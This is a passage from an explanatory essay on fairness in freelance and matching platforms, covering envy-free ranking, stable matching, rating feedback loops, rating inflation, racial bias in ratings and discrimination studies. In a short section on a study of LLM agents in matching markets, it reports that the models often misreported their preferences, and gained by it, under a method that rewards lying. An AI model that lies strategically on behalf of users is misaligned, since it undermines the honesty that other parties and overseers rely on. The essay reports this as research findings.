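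### Envy and the product of utilities

Even with a guaranteed minimum, one worker could get exactly that minimum while an equally good one gets ten times as much. The stricter test of envy-freeness requires that nobody would prefer the opportunities of another person on the same side of the market. A matching is doubly envy-free when this holds for both workers and clients.

*Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) applies this test to platforms where people on each side see ranked lists of people on the other, and two people match only if they choose each other. A person's opportunities are their places in the lists that the other side sees. Gus envies Hana if he would expect more matches with her places than with his own.

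A platform can remove all envy by shuffling every list, but this wastes top places on workers who don't want them. If Hana is fully booked and doesn't want the groomer's job, a shuffled list still puts Hana first half the time. Always putting Gus first would help Gus without hurting Hana, and Hana wouldn't envy Gus for a place Hana has no use for.

A better way to limit envy is to maximize the product of people's utilities, which economists call Nash social welfare. Suppose a platform can give two workers utilities of either (10, 1) or (5, 5). Maximizing the sum favors the first option, but maximizing the product favors the second, since 25 is more than 10. Maximizing the product doesn't always lead to equality, though. It favors (8, 4), with a product of 32, over (5, 5), while maximizing the lower of the two utilities favors (5, 5). In general, the product rises when one person's utility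 grows by a larger factor than the other's shrinks.

The product rule also helps Fay in the earlier example, where two clients each see one name. Eli's relevance scores are 0.8 for the first client and 0.5 for the second, and Fay's are 0.3 and 0.4. Maximizing the sum shows Eli to both clients and leaves Fay with nothing. Maximizing the product shows Eli to the first client and Fay to the second, so Eli expects 0.8 matches and Fay 0.4. Both do better than the 0.65 and 0.35 they would expect from a coin toss, and neither would want to swap.

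Tomita and Yokoyama use one product for each side of the market. Their software improves one side's lists while holding the other's fixed, then switches sides, and repeats until the lists settle. They prove that if people look only at the first name, lists that maximize both products are doubly envy-free. For longer lists, the result is approximate and requires each person to have enough others like them on their side of the market.

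They tested the method on a simulated market with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other. The table compares the method with maximizing the total number of matches. "Agreement" is the weight that people's preferences give to general popularity rather than individual taste. The envy columns count the pairs of people on the larger side in which one envies the other.

| Agreement | Matches, maximizing the total | Matches, maximizing the products | Envious pairs, maximizing the total | Envious pairs, maximizing the products |
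|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136.4 | 136.0 | 20.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 107.9 | 105.6 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 536.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 90.5 | 79.6 | 1,728.9 | 2.1 |

Removing nearly all envy reduced the number of matches by 0.3 percent when tastes differed and by 12 percent when people mostly agreed on who was best. The drop was larger still with data on 400 users of a Japanese dating service, where matches fell from 111 to 90 and envious pairs from 765 to 45.

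Dating differs from hiring in ways that affect these numbers. The method counts every match equally, but a $200 job and a $20,000 job are not worth the same to a designer. The researchers also offer a setting between the two rules, so a platform could accept some envy to get more matches.

### Stable matches and who makes the offers

Envy-freeness compares people on the same side of the market, while stability concerns pairs of clients and workers. A matching is stable if everyone prefers their match to having none, and no client and worker would both rather have each other than the partners they got. A client and worker who did prefer each other would have a reason to drop their partners and make their own deal, perhaps off the platform.

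The best-known way to find a stable matching is deferred acceptance, developed by the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley. Each client makes an offer to their favorite worker. Each worker provisionally keeps the best offer so far and declines the rest. Declined clients then try their next choice, and matches become final when no client has another offer to make.

The outcome can depend on who makes the offers. Suppose two clients and two designers have these preferences.

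| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Groomer | Gus | Hana |
| Café owner | Hana | Gus |
| Gus | Café owner | Groomer |
| Hana | Groomer | Café owner |

If the clients make the offers, the groomer asks Gus and the café owner asks Hana. Neither designer has another offer, so both accept. Each client gets their first choice, and each designer gets their second. If the designers make the offers, each designer gets their first choice, and each client gets their second. Both matchings are stable. In larger markets too, deferred acceptance gives everyone on the offering side the best partner they could have in any stable matching, and gives everyone on the other side the worst.

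A platform could therefore favor clients over workers while truthfully describing its matches as stable. In this example, tossing a coin to decide which side makes the offers would be fairer, because all four people would have an even chance of getting their first choice.

Upwork doesn't use deferred acceptance now. Workers pay Connects to send each "proposal", and the client chooses among them. Deferred acceptance assumes that offers are free and, in the simple form described here, that each worker takes one job and nobody bargains over the price. It would fit Upwork better if clients' and workers' agents submitted rankings to a central system.

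Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested language models in such a system. They gave five agents on each side a list of preferences and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, matching method, set of preferences and scenario (a job market, high school admissions or nursery places). For comparison, the agents also negotiated freely in messages for up to 30 rounds.

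Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86 percent of trials in every combination. When the researchers paired agents at random to negotiate, no combination exceeded 60 percent. Agents that could choose whom to message usually stayed below 70 percent, though they reached 99 or 100 percent with a few sets of preferences.

Under deferred acceptance, the side that makes the offers also does best by ranking its options honestly, but people often don't realize this. In two of the markets, the models ranked their options honestly 95 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for people in an earlier experiment. Under a different method that rewards lying, the models lied often and usually gained from it.

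The models performed somewhat worse when the task was described as hiring than in the other two scenarios, even though the underlying preferences were the same. Across all the methods that used submitted rankings, the models' rankings were honest 58 percent of the time when the instructions described job seekers and companies, and 62 percent when they described schools or nurseries. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.2, one of the two models tested.

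The experiment leaves out the side that receives the offers, which can gain by lying. If Gus's agent falsely reports that Gus won't work for the groomer, the groomer turns to Hana. Hana prefers the groomer and drops the café owner, who then turns to Gus. Both designers now have their first choice. No method can always produce stable matches and also make honesty best for everyone. The experiment also gave the agents their preferences, whereas a real agent would have to work out what its user wants.

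### Does fairness to workers have to cost clients?

The losses to clients so far are mostly measured by adding up the relevance of the names on a list. This treats a busy designer as just as useful to the tenth client as to the first. Suppose ten clients each see one name, and the platform shows all ten Ana, whose relevance is 0.9 but who can take only two jobs. The total relevance is 9.0. If the platform instead shows Ana to two clients and each of four other designers, whose relevance is 0.8, to two more, the total is 8.2, which is a 9 percent loss for clients by this measure.

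But Ana can work for only two of the ten, so showing Ana to everyone produces an expected 1.8 good matches, compared with 8.2 if the platform spreads the clients out. This problem is called congestion. The eight clients whom Ana turns down can search again, so they may lose days rather than the whole project. A platform that cared only about clients would still want to spread them out, as long as the other designers could do the work.

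Some of the simulations support this. When Seputis and colleagues limited how many buyers each item could serve, guarantees with γ of about 0.3 to 0.6 could raise the share of items sold, because popular items didn't sell out as early. They also reported a higher total sales value, but they had assigned higher values to less popular items, so that gain may not carry over to a real market.

How fairness affects the number of matches also depends on the method it replaces. Many platforms with two-way matching sort people by how likely both sides are to be interested. In Tomita and Yokoyama's simulation, maximizing the products produced more matches than this method when agreement was 0.6 or lower, for example 92.1 compared with 88.2. The common method produced slightly more at 0.8, and many more in the Japanese dating data, with 106 matches to 90. A platform that already sorts this way might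 therefore gain matches by becoming fairer, but only if clients' tastes vary enough.

Field experiments can show how real clients respond. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* (Horton, 2017) describes an experiment on oDesk, the marketplace that later became Upwork. Software recommended candidates to some employers, choosing people who were relevant, able and available, which should limit congestion. Employers who received recommendations for technical vacancies filled 20 percent more of those vacancies than the control group did.

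Horton found no evidence that the extra recruits displaced candidates the software hadn't recommended. The recommendations also worked best for vacancies likely to attract few applicants. This suggests that recommending someone can create a hire that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so helping one worker need not hurt another. But Horton didn't test a fairness rule. The recommended workers were much like those employers recruited on their own, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the software recommended newcomers.

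A more recent experiment did move overlooked people up the list. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) describes the experiment, done with Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job-matching service where recruiters browse recommended candidates and message those who interest them. The service had ranked candidates by their predicted chance of a match, which concentrated attention on people who already did well. In its records, people with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while extra matches for successful candidates did little to keep them.

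The researchers raised the scores of candidates who had recently received fewer than three scouts. Only candidates who scored above a set minimum for the job got the boost, and it shrank as they appeared near the top of more lists. From November 10 to December 8, 2025, about 3,000 recruiters saw the adjusted rankings and about 3,000 saw the old ones. The analysis covered roughly 20,000 candidates in each group, including some who appeared in both.

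With the adjusted rankings, candidates' odds of leaving the service were 4.3 percent lower and the total number of matches was 5.4 percent higher. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.128 for leaving), so chance could explain both. The researchers also found no evidence that more companies left, but that estimate was imprecise. The difference was 0.6 percentage points (p = 0.77), which implies that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 percentage points in the share of companies leaving to a rise of about 5.

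The experiment therefore didn't detect any harm to clients, but it couldn't rule it out. It lasted only four weeks, and the researchers didn't check separately whether the boosted candidates received more scouts or matches. Their aim was also to keep candidates on the service, not to make it fairer. These goals overlap when overlooked people leave, but they could diverge. Ute and colleagues plan to use more signals to predict who will leave, and a platform that could do this well would have little commercial reason to help a worker who gets few jobs but has nowhere else to go.

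## How ratings feed back into who gets work

A designer who wins a job this month is more likely to win one next month, because the first job usually leads to a review. The review changes the designer's score, which affects their place in search results or, on some platforms, their pay. A higher place brings more jobs, which bring more reviews. Tran Nhat and Teubner (2025), in *Expectation vs. reality*, call this a positive feedback loop between reputation and hiring.

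*Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?* (Hasan and Hasan, 2026) describes how the two largest freelance sites in its study score freelancers on more than star ratings. Fiverr sorts freelancers into levels that clients can see, based partly on ratings, how often they answer a first message within 24 hours, and a Success Score that covers communication, late deliveries and cancellations. Upwork calculates a Job Success Score from contract outcomes and client feedback, and warns freelancers that they may struggle to reach new clients if their score is below 79 percent.

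### How luck separates equal workers

A simple model called a Pólya urn shows what this loop can do even when no worker is better than another. Suppose every job goes to one of two equally good designers, Ana or Ben. An urn starts with one ball per designer. For each job, someone draws a ball at random, gives the job to the designer it stands for, and puts the ball back along with another for the same designer. The extra ball represents the new review.

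Ana and Ben are equally likely to get the first job. If Ana gets it, the urn then holds two balls for Ana and one for Ben, so she has a two-thirds chance of getting the second job. The chance that Ana gets both jobs is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Ben has the same chance of getting both, which leaves a one-third chance that they get one each. After n jobs, every split is equally likely, with a chance of 1/(n + 1). In the long run, Ana's share of the jobs settles at some number between 0 and 1, and every number is equally likely.

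Ana's early luck has a lasting effect. After winning the first job, Ana can expect to win two-thirds of all later jobs. That expected share rises to three-quarters if Ana also wins the second job and falls to one-half if Ana loses it. The average of these two shares, weighted by their chances, is still two-thirds.

After 100 jobs, there is about a 51 percent chance that one of the two designers has received at least 75 of them. If a coin toss had decided every job, that chance would be less than one in a million. A client who compared their records would probably conclude that the busier designer was better.

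The outcome depends heavily on how much the first few jobs count. If the urn starts with ten balls for each designer, winning the first job raises Ana's expected share only to 52 percent. The chance that either designer ends up with more than three-quarters of the work falls from 50 percent to about 2 percent. A platform can get a similar effect by giving workers some exposure that doesn't depend on their past jobs, as FairRec does with its guaranteed minimum.

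The urn model leaves out a lot. Clients also look at prices and portfolios, busy designers turn work down, and a bad review can push a designer down the list. But the model shows that a large gap in jobs and reviews doesn't by itself establish a gap in ability.

### Getting the first review

A worker with no reviews needs a job to earn one, but clients prefer workers who already have reviews. This is called the cold-start problem. *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2013) explains why it can persist even when every client behaves sensibly. The first client to hire a newcomer spends time explaining the job and risks getting bad work, but the resulting review helps every later client and lets a good worker charge more. The newcomer might gladly pay the first client for the chance, but a marketplace doesn't usually allow wages below zero, and a promise to work for less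 later is hard to enforce. Clients therefore hire too few newcomers.

Pallais tested this on oDesk in 2010. She invited data-entry workers to apply for ten-hour jobs copying census records into a spreadsheet, and 3,767 people applied at $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and used the other 2,815 as a control group. Hired workers who did the job received a rating from one to five based on measures such as speed, accuracy and meeting the deadline. Half of those hired could also receive a detailed comment on these measures if they scored at least four. The others got only a bland sentence, typical of oDesk, saying it had been a pleasure to work with them.

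Among people who had never had an oDesk job, 12 percent of the control group found work in the next two months and earned $10 on average, counting those who earned nothing. Of those given one job and a bland comment, 30 percent found work, and average earnings were $27. The same treatment had no measurable effect on experienced workers, since clients could already learn something about them from their records. Detailed comments did help experienced workers: those who received them earned $187 on average, compared with $101 for those who received the bland comment.

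The timing suggests that the ratings, rather than the hiring itself, improved the workers' chances of getting other jobs. While the hired workers were still doing the job, clients could see that someone had hired them, but the workers got no more outside jobs than the control group. Their chances improved in the week after the ratings appeared.

More information helped some workers and hurt others. Among workers who scored four or five, revealing that they had met the deadline raised their earnings over the next two months by $24, while revealing that they had missed it lowered their earnings by $35.

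The hired workers' gains could have come from other workers' losses. To check, Pallais compared job categories the experiment affected more with those it affected less. Total employment rose in the more affected categories, while average wages fell. This suggests that the new reviews created work but also exposed established workers to more competition. Pallais estimates that, under plausible assumptions, the total benefits exceeded the cost of the experiment, even though nobody used the data the workers had entered.

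Newcomers who can't wait for such an experiment often work for low pay to get their first reviews. One Bangladeshi designer told Hasan and Hasan that he took several projects for $5 to $10 each to raise his visibility and rating. Others may give up. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), a theoretical paper about platforms for online creators, shows how newcomers who expect little exposure put in less effort. The platform then correctly finds their work to be poor and tests fewer newcomers.

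### When almost everyone has five stars

Clients have become more generous with stars over time, which makes ratings less informative. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large online labor market where the share of perfect ratings rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years. To test whether workers had improved or clients had lowered their standards, they trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the written comment, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more positive, but much less so than the stars. More than half of the rise in scores came from lower standards.

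For ten months, the platform also asked clients for a private rating that it showed no one. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the clients who said privately they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4 percent still gave four or more stars in public.

The researchers attribute this to clients' reluctance to give bad public ratings, which hurt the worker and may leave the client feeling guilty or dealing with an angry message. As bad ratings become rarer, each one does more damage, so clients become even less willing to give them. When the platform started showing averages of the private ratings to other clients, those ratings began to rise too, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed.

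Rating inflation leaves little difference between a good score and a bad one. Suppose most web designers on a site average between 4.8 and 5.0. A designer with 19 five-star reviews and a single one-star review averages 4.8, at the bottom of that range. The platform in the study also weighted each rating by the value of the job. Under that rule, a designer with five stars on ten $200 jobs and three stars on one $2,000 job would average 4.0, compared with 4.8 if all ratings counted equally.

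### Stars, thumbs and race

A small bias in ratings can therefore have a large effect on income. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles documented a case on a platform that matches home-repair workers with customers in the United States and Canada. According to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*, they analyzed 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings. White workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. White workers received top marks 86.9 percent of the time and non-white workers 83.4 percent, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour*.

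On this platform, a lower average rating reduced the share of revenue that a worker kept from later jobs. Non-white workers earned an estimated 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned.

The platform then replaced the stars, without announcing the change, with a thumbs up or thumbs down for whether the customer would use the worker again. Under the new system, white workers received positive ratings 95.9 percent of the time and non-white workers 95.4 percent. Among workers who joined after the switch, the researchers found no racial difference in earnings for the same job. These workers provide a clean test of the new system because they had no old star ratings that could still affect their pay.

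The researchers' explanation is that a five-star scale lets a customer take off one star and still feel generous, whereas giving a thumbs down means calling good work bad, which is a much bigger step. But the platform had changed the question as well as the scale, so the field data can't separate their effects. The researchers also ran online experiments in which people rated equivalent work by white and non-white workers. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale. These beliefs had less effect when participants used thumbs, or when they used five stars but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. This supports the researchers' explanation and suggests that a platform could keep its stars if it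 asked a better question.

The study covered only male workers, so it doesn't show whether the same change would help women. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from less biased judgment. When about 95 percent of ratings are positive, scores differ so little that they have little effect on pay under a formula. That protects workers from small biases, but it also stops rewarding excellent work over good work. The researchers reply that the five-star scale rarely made that distinction anyway, since 85 percent of customers already gave five stars.

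Results from the ridesharing site BlaBlaCar suggest the opposite about how much detail ratings should carry. Passengers there choose drivers for long trips after seeing their names, photos and reviews. Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, found that new drivers from ethnic minorities earned 11.6 percent less revenue than similar drivers from the majority, and that the gap became small and statistically insignificant after about 20 reviews. A French rail strike provided a natural experiment by filling cars and speeding up reviews. Drivers who worked on strike days earned more afterward, and the gain was 61 percent larger for minority drivers.

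Using an economic model, Lambin and Palikot estimate that passengers expected a ride worth 3.06 out of five from minority drivers with no reviews, but these drivers' actual ratings averaged 4.92. Minority drivers corrected this mistake by charging less at first and working harder for good reviews. In the model, more informative ratings reduced the gap in expected profits between new minority drivers and other new drivers from €32.70 to €26.00, and noisier ratings widened it to €39.10.

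The two studies are compatible because they concern prejudice at different stages. BlaBlaCar's passengers misjudged drivers before the ride, and honest reviews corrected the error. The home-repair customers showed bias in the reviews themselves, so collecting more reviews would not have removed it. A platform needs to find out which problem it has before it simplifies its rating scale. Where customers already give nearly everyone five stars, switching to thumbs up or down probably loses little information.

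### Are ratings fair because they report customers' experience?

Platforms can defend the loop by saying that they only pass on what customers think. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Customers report their experience honestly.
2. Their experience depends on how well the worker did the job.
3. The platform's score sums up these reports accurately for every worker.
4. Workers with better scores should get more work or better pay.

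Many clients publicly praise workers they wouldn't rehire, so their ratings are hard to trust. Most of them mean to be kind, but inflated ratings hurt workers who happen to have a strict client, and an honest four-star rating can do a designer more harm than undeserved five-star ratings do to anyone else.

Customers can also honestly misjudge the cause of a bad experience. Hasan and Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers about disruptions including power cuts, internet failures and the government's nationwide internet shutdown in July 2024. One web designer had six or seven projects when the shutdown began and lost five clients. The two who stayed had seen news of the shutdown on the BBC. Another freelancer lost power just before a deadline and got a bad review. He suspected the client thought he was lying.

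Of the 65 disruptions that the freelancers described, 44 caused no lasting loss. In another 17, a client left, hired someone else or gave a bad rating. Only two of these 17 involved a bad rating, and the researchers heard only the freelancers' side, so the study provides better evidence of lost clients than of unfair scores. Still, a client abroad sees only that the freelancer has stopped replying, and the platform records the client's judgment but not the power cut that explains it. Under Fiverr's guidance, an unresponsive client won't lower a freelancer's Success Score, but there is no similar allowance for a freelancer's own outage.

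Customers' expectations can affect their judgment too, as the home-repair ratings suggest for race. The evidence on gender is mixed. In an online experiment with 198 people, Tran Nhat and Teubner varied a worker's gender, field and performance. They expected participants to think more highly of workers who fit their field's gender stereotype, such as a man in a technical job, but found no such effect overall. In an exploratory analysis, participants who strongly associated a field with one gender expected more from workers who fit the stereotype and judged them more leniently when they fell short.

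Two earlier experiments found that customers punished women more than men for poor work but treated them equally for good work. A series of four experiments found no gender bias and estimated that any difference was below 0.2 stars. A difference that small could still matter, since a racial difference of 0.07 stars went with a 9 percent gap in earnings.

Even accurate reviews don't give every worker an accurate score, because a score covers only the jobs a worker managed to get. A worker with no reviews may be excellent. In the urn example, Ana and Ben do equally good work, but Ana may have 97 reviews when Ben has three. Clients who treat the number of reviews as a sign of quality would wrongly conclude that Ana is more skilled, when the difference is due to luck.

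The last premise is about how much a score should matter, and the platform is responsible for that decision. A customer who gives four stars hasn't asked anyone to cut the worker's pay. The racial difference in ratings on the home-repair site was about 1.5 percent of the average score, but the platform's pay formula helped turn it into a 9 percent difference in income. Platforms need some consequences for bad work, to protect clients and to give workers a reason to do well. Ratings seem good enough to identify a worker who repeatedly misses deadlines, but they provide much weaker grounds for paying someone with 4.79 stars more than someone with 4.72.

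### Giving unknown workers a try

A platform can weaken the loop by deliberately trying people it knows little about, which computer scientists call exploration. Choosing whoever looks best on current evidence is called exploitation. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) compared the two in software that selects job applicants for interviews.

The exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each person's estimated quality. Suppose Ana has an estimate of 0.80 with a margin of 0.05, and Kei, a new designer, has an estimate of 0.70 with a margin of 0.25. The software compares the upper ends of the two ranges, 0.85 for Ana and 0.95 for Kei, and tries Kei first. If Kei's reviews confirm the estimate of 0.70 and shrink the margin to 0.05, Kei's total falls to 0.75 and the software goes back to Ana. Newcomers therefore get a chance, but their advantage lasts only while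 their estimates are uncertain. A lottery, by contrast, gives people with similar estimates similar chances, even if one has 200 reviews and the other has none.

Li and colleagues tested the method on past applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs such as consulting and data science. The table compares the company's recruiters with two algorithms, a standard one that only exploits and one that also explores.

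| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm did better than the recruiters on both measures. Compared with the standard algorithm, it chose almost six times the share of Black and Hispanic applicants, but led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews. The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the researchers couldn't observe whether applicants the company never interviewed would have been hired. Hiring decisions also reflect the company's judgment, which may be biased, although the researchers found some signs that workers with higher scores from the algorithms performed better at work.

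The company would pay for the extra interviews and use what it learned from them. In a marketplace, one client pays to try a worker, and other clients benefit from the result. If Kei builds a bad website, the groomer loses time and money, and the next client learns to avoid Kei. A groomer who buys one website a year has little reason to take that risk, and an agent that serves only the groomer has no reason to suggest hiring Kei unless Kei is cheaper or looks promising enough.

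The platform is better placed to pay because it earns fees on every later job a successful newcomer gets. It could waive its fee on a first contract, refund a client whose trial goes wrong, or start newcomers on small jobs. Pallais spent an average of $16.64 per hire, and each hired worker earned about $20 more over the next two months and about $66 more over six. If a platform instead tests newcomers by adding them to shortlists without telling clients, the clients unknowingly bear the risk of its experiment. Established workers also lose some jobs to newcomers, and a newcomer who does badly is left with a public record of it.

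### When an agent reads every review

Human clients often skim reviews. In Pallais's experiment, workers earned less if a comment said they had missed a deadline, but not if it ranked them in the bottom third for speed or accuracy. One possible reason is that the deadline came first in the comment, and most clients had to click to see the rest. An AI agent can read the whole comment, along with every other review the worker has received.

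AI agents could make ratings more useful by reading the written comments, which have inflated less than stars and could reveal differences that the averages hide. An agent could also notice that a designer's only bad review came during a nationwide blackout, if someone mentioned the blackout. But workers would no longer benefit from clients forgetting or overlooking an old mistake. And once clients know that agents search their comments for criticism, they may start to inflate the comments too, as they did with private ratings that became public.

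Agents also seem to give ratings more weight than people do. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 language models in more than 80,000 simulated shopping choices and found that ratings nearly decided the models' choices, a far larger effect than in people. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models choosing among Amazon sellers relied mostly on rating and price, whereas Amazon's own algorithm favored products that Amazon sold or shipped. This could help a well-rated worker whom the platform ranks low. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that the weight given to ratings varies widely between models. These experiments concern products, and agents may behave differently when they hire people.

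An agent can notice the difference between 4.79 and 4.72 stars every time, while a person might miss it or care more about a portfolio. In the urn model, Ben still has a one-third chance of getting the second job after losing the first. If an agent always chose the designer with more reviews, Ana would get the second job and every job after it.

Limits on how much one worker can do may prevent a cold-start trap, in which workers with few or poor ratings don't get hired and so can't improve their ratings. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 language-model agents each hired one of 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days, and the expected trap didn't appear. On the first day, the most popular company was the first choice of 14 to 37 agents, depending on the simulation. It couldn't carry all those loads, and its price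 rose. Agents then turned to other companies, including some with no ratings. One company with a true reliability of 0.90 started with a score of only 0.25 from four reviews, but it carried 81 loads and finished with a score of 0.84.

Showing the agents each company's true reliability instead of its rating had no detectable effect on how concentrated their choices were. Showing them how much capacity each company had left that day reduced concentration by about a third and doubled the customers' gains, because fewer loads went undelivered. A freelance platform could similarly show agents which designers have time for a new project.

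Freelancers may not get the same protection from congestion. In the simulation, the trucking companies' total capacity was only 1.3 times the expected demand, so the favorites filled up quickly. Real labor platforms have many more workers than jobs at any time, and about 160 million people have registered worldwide, according to *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025). When the best-rated designer is busy, an agent can probably find another with hundreds of good reviews before considering someone with none.

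## Discrimination: what it is and what studies of gig platforms found

A designer with excellent reviews can lose a job because of the name, photo or country on their profile. Abramova's *No matter what the name, we're all the same?* (2022) follows economists in defining discrimination as treating members of one group differently from, and usually worse than, equally productive members of another. Lawyers mostly classify discrimination by what someone did, while economists classify it by why they did it, so the same decision can be classified both ways.

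### One client, four kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or national origin. The dog groomer would be doing this if they skipped every designer's profile that came from Kenya.

The groomer might instead have nothing against Kenyans but accept only designers who can take calls on weekday afternoons in California, which is the middle of the night in Nairobi. This could be disparate impact, where a rule that appears neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. If the job needs live calls, the groomer has a reason for the rule. The rule is much harder to defend if the job is a simple website that a designer could build overnight.

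Economists distinguish two reasons the groomer might skip the Kenyan profiles. In taste-based discrimination, the groomer dislikes working with Kenyans and would avoid them even if their work were just as good. In statistical discrimination, the groomer has no such dislike but can't tell how good a designer is, so uses the designer's country as a clue. Either way, a good Kenyan designer loses the job because of where they come from.

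According to Abramova, economists often see statistical discrimination as a rational response to limited information. That view assumes clients' beliefs are accurate. Lambin and Palikot found that BlaBlaCar passengers badly underestimated new minority drivers, so their choices were poorly informed but not necessarily hostile.

The two motives lead to different reactions to new information. Suppose the groomer believes that 80 percent of American designers are good but only 60 percent of Kenyan designers are. A good designer gets five stars on 90 percent of jobs and a poor one on 60 percent. By Bayes' rule, each five-star review multiplies the odds that a designer is good by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After ten such reviews, the groomer should be 99.6 percent sure that an American designer is good and 98.9 percent sure that a Kenyan one is. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to less than one,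 but a groomer who dislikes Kenyans would still choose the American.

Inflated ratings weaken this effect. If poor designers get five stars on 85 percent of jobs, then after ten perfect reviews each, the groomer is 88 percent sure that the American is good and 73 percent sure that the Kenyan is. A client with no dislike of Kenyans could therefore keep avoiding good Kenyan designers for a long time.

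### What a gap in outcomes can establish

*Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites earlier research in which women on platforms earned about two-thirds of men's rates. Clients may have paid women less for the same work, or women may have asked for less or sold different services.

Suppose moving jobs pay $40 an hour and shopping jobs pay $20, whoever does them. If three-quarters of the men do moving and three-quarters of the women do shopping, men average $35 an hour and women $25, even though no client pays a woman less than a man for the same job. If women do shopping jobs because clients won't hire them as movers, a researcher who compares only people in the same line of work will miss the discrimination.

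Researchers can look for the cause in several ways, all of which have limits. They can use software to scrape data from public web pages without the platform's permission. Scraped data covers thousands of real workers, but it can only establish correlations, and it rarely includes the quality of the work or the jobs a worker failed to get.

An audit is a systematic test of how a platform treats different people. Auditors may inspect its code, recruit its users or scrape its pages. Auditors without inside access can see how the platform ranks people but usually have to guess why.

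In a field experiment, researchers change one thing in a real market, such as the name on a request, and compare the responses. This can show that the name made a difference, but it doesn't show the motive unless the researchers also vary how much information people have. Edelman and colleagues used this method and found that Airbnb hosts were less likely to rent to racial minorities. Other researchers found that Uber drivers canceled on men with Black-sounding names more than twice as often as on other men. The victims in both cases were customers, so fairness to both sides also depends on how workers treat clients.

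Abramova ran a choice experiment in which participants chose among invented ride offers that varied the names of the driver and a fellow passenger, the driver's experience and reviews, and the price. European participants were less willing to book a ride with a man who had a Middle Eastern name, and discounts and favorable information only partly made up for it. Abramova treats this as taste-based discrimination because there is no evidence that drivers' ethnicity affects the quality of the ride. However, participants might have wrongly believed it does. Participants also disliked offers that hid people's names, which is a problem for platforms that want to prevent discrimination by concealing identities.

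### TaskRabbit and Fiverr in 2015

In late 2015, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues scraped the profiles of all 3,707 workers on TaskRabbit and 9,788 workers from nine categories on Fiverr for *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017). Neither site listed workers' race or gender, so the researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label both from the profile photos. These labels reflect how a client might see a worker, which may differ from how the worker identifies. More than half of the Fiverr workers had no race and gender labels, often because they used a logo or had no picture.

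The researchers then used regression, a statistical method, to compare workers who were similar on other recorded measures. The table shows the main results.

| | TaskRabbit | Fiverr |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | White women had 10% fewer than white men, and Asian men 13% fewer | Black workers had 38% fewer than white workers |
| Ratings | Black workers had lower ratings than white workers | Black and Asian workers had lower ratings than white workers, and women had higher ratings than men |
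| Search rank | Rank was linked to race and gender, but the pattern varied by city | No measure was linked to rank |

The review gaps on the two sites mean different things. On TaskRabbit, the researchers compared workers who had completed similar numbers of tasks, so white women's 10 percent shortfall suggests that clients reviewed them less often. It doesn't show that clients hired them less often. On Fiverr, the comparison didn't account for completed jobs, so Black workers may have had fewer reviews because they made fewer sales. It also didn't account for a worker's country, and clients on a global site may avoid workers from certain countries.

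The rating gaps also varied in size. On TaskRabbit, white workers averaged 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 and Black workers 0.97. On Fiverr, the median rating was 4.8 for white workers and 4.6 for Black workers.

Several results don't fit a simple pattern of bias against women and minorities. Women on Fiverr had higher ratings than men, especially in database work, where only 14 percent of workers were women. The researchers suggest that women may need to be exceptionally good to succeed in fields dominated by men. The results for Asian workers on Fiverr are confusing. According to the paper's summary, their ratings were higher than other workers', but its regressions indicate that they were lower than white workers'.

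In TaskRabbit's search results across the ten largest cities, white women and Black men ranked lower than white men with similar records, but Black women ranked higher. Women ranked lower than men in New York but higher in San Francisco and Chicago. Northeastern University's *Researchers find racial, gender bias in online freelance marketplaces* quotes Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, as saying that both white and Black women consistently ranked lower, which contradicts the paper's result for Black women.

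Hannák and colleagues think TaskRabbit probably didn't design its search to favor any group. More plausibly, the algorithm used clients' behavior, such as reviews or clicks, and so picked up their biases. Wilson added that the effects were subtle, and that rankings would have been much more skewed if feedback had been a major factor. He also acknowledged that the team couldn't check the quality of the work or what kinds of clients were searching. Many workers appeared in several searches, so the study had fewer independent cases than search results.

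The Fiverr result is weak evidence that its ranking was fair. The researchers found no link between rank and anything they measured, including ratings, which Fiverr claimed to sort by. If they couldn't detect that link, they could also have missed one with race.

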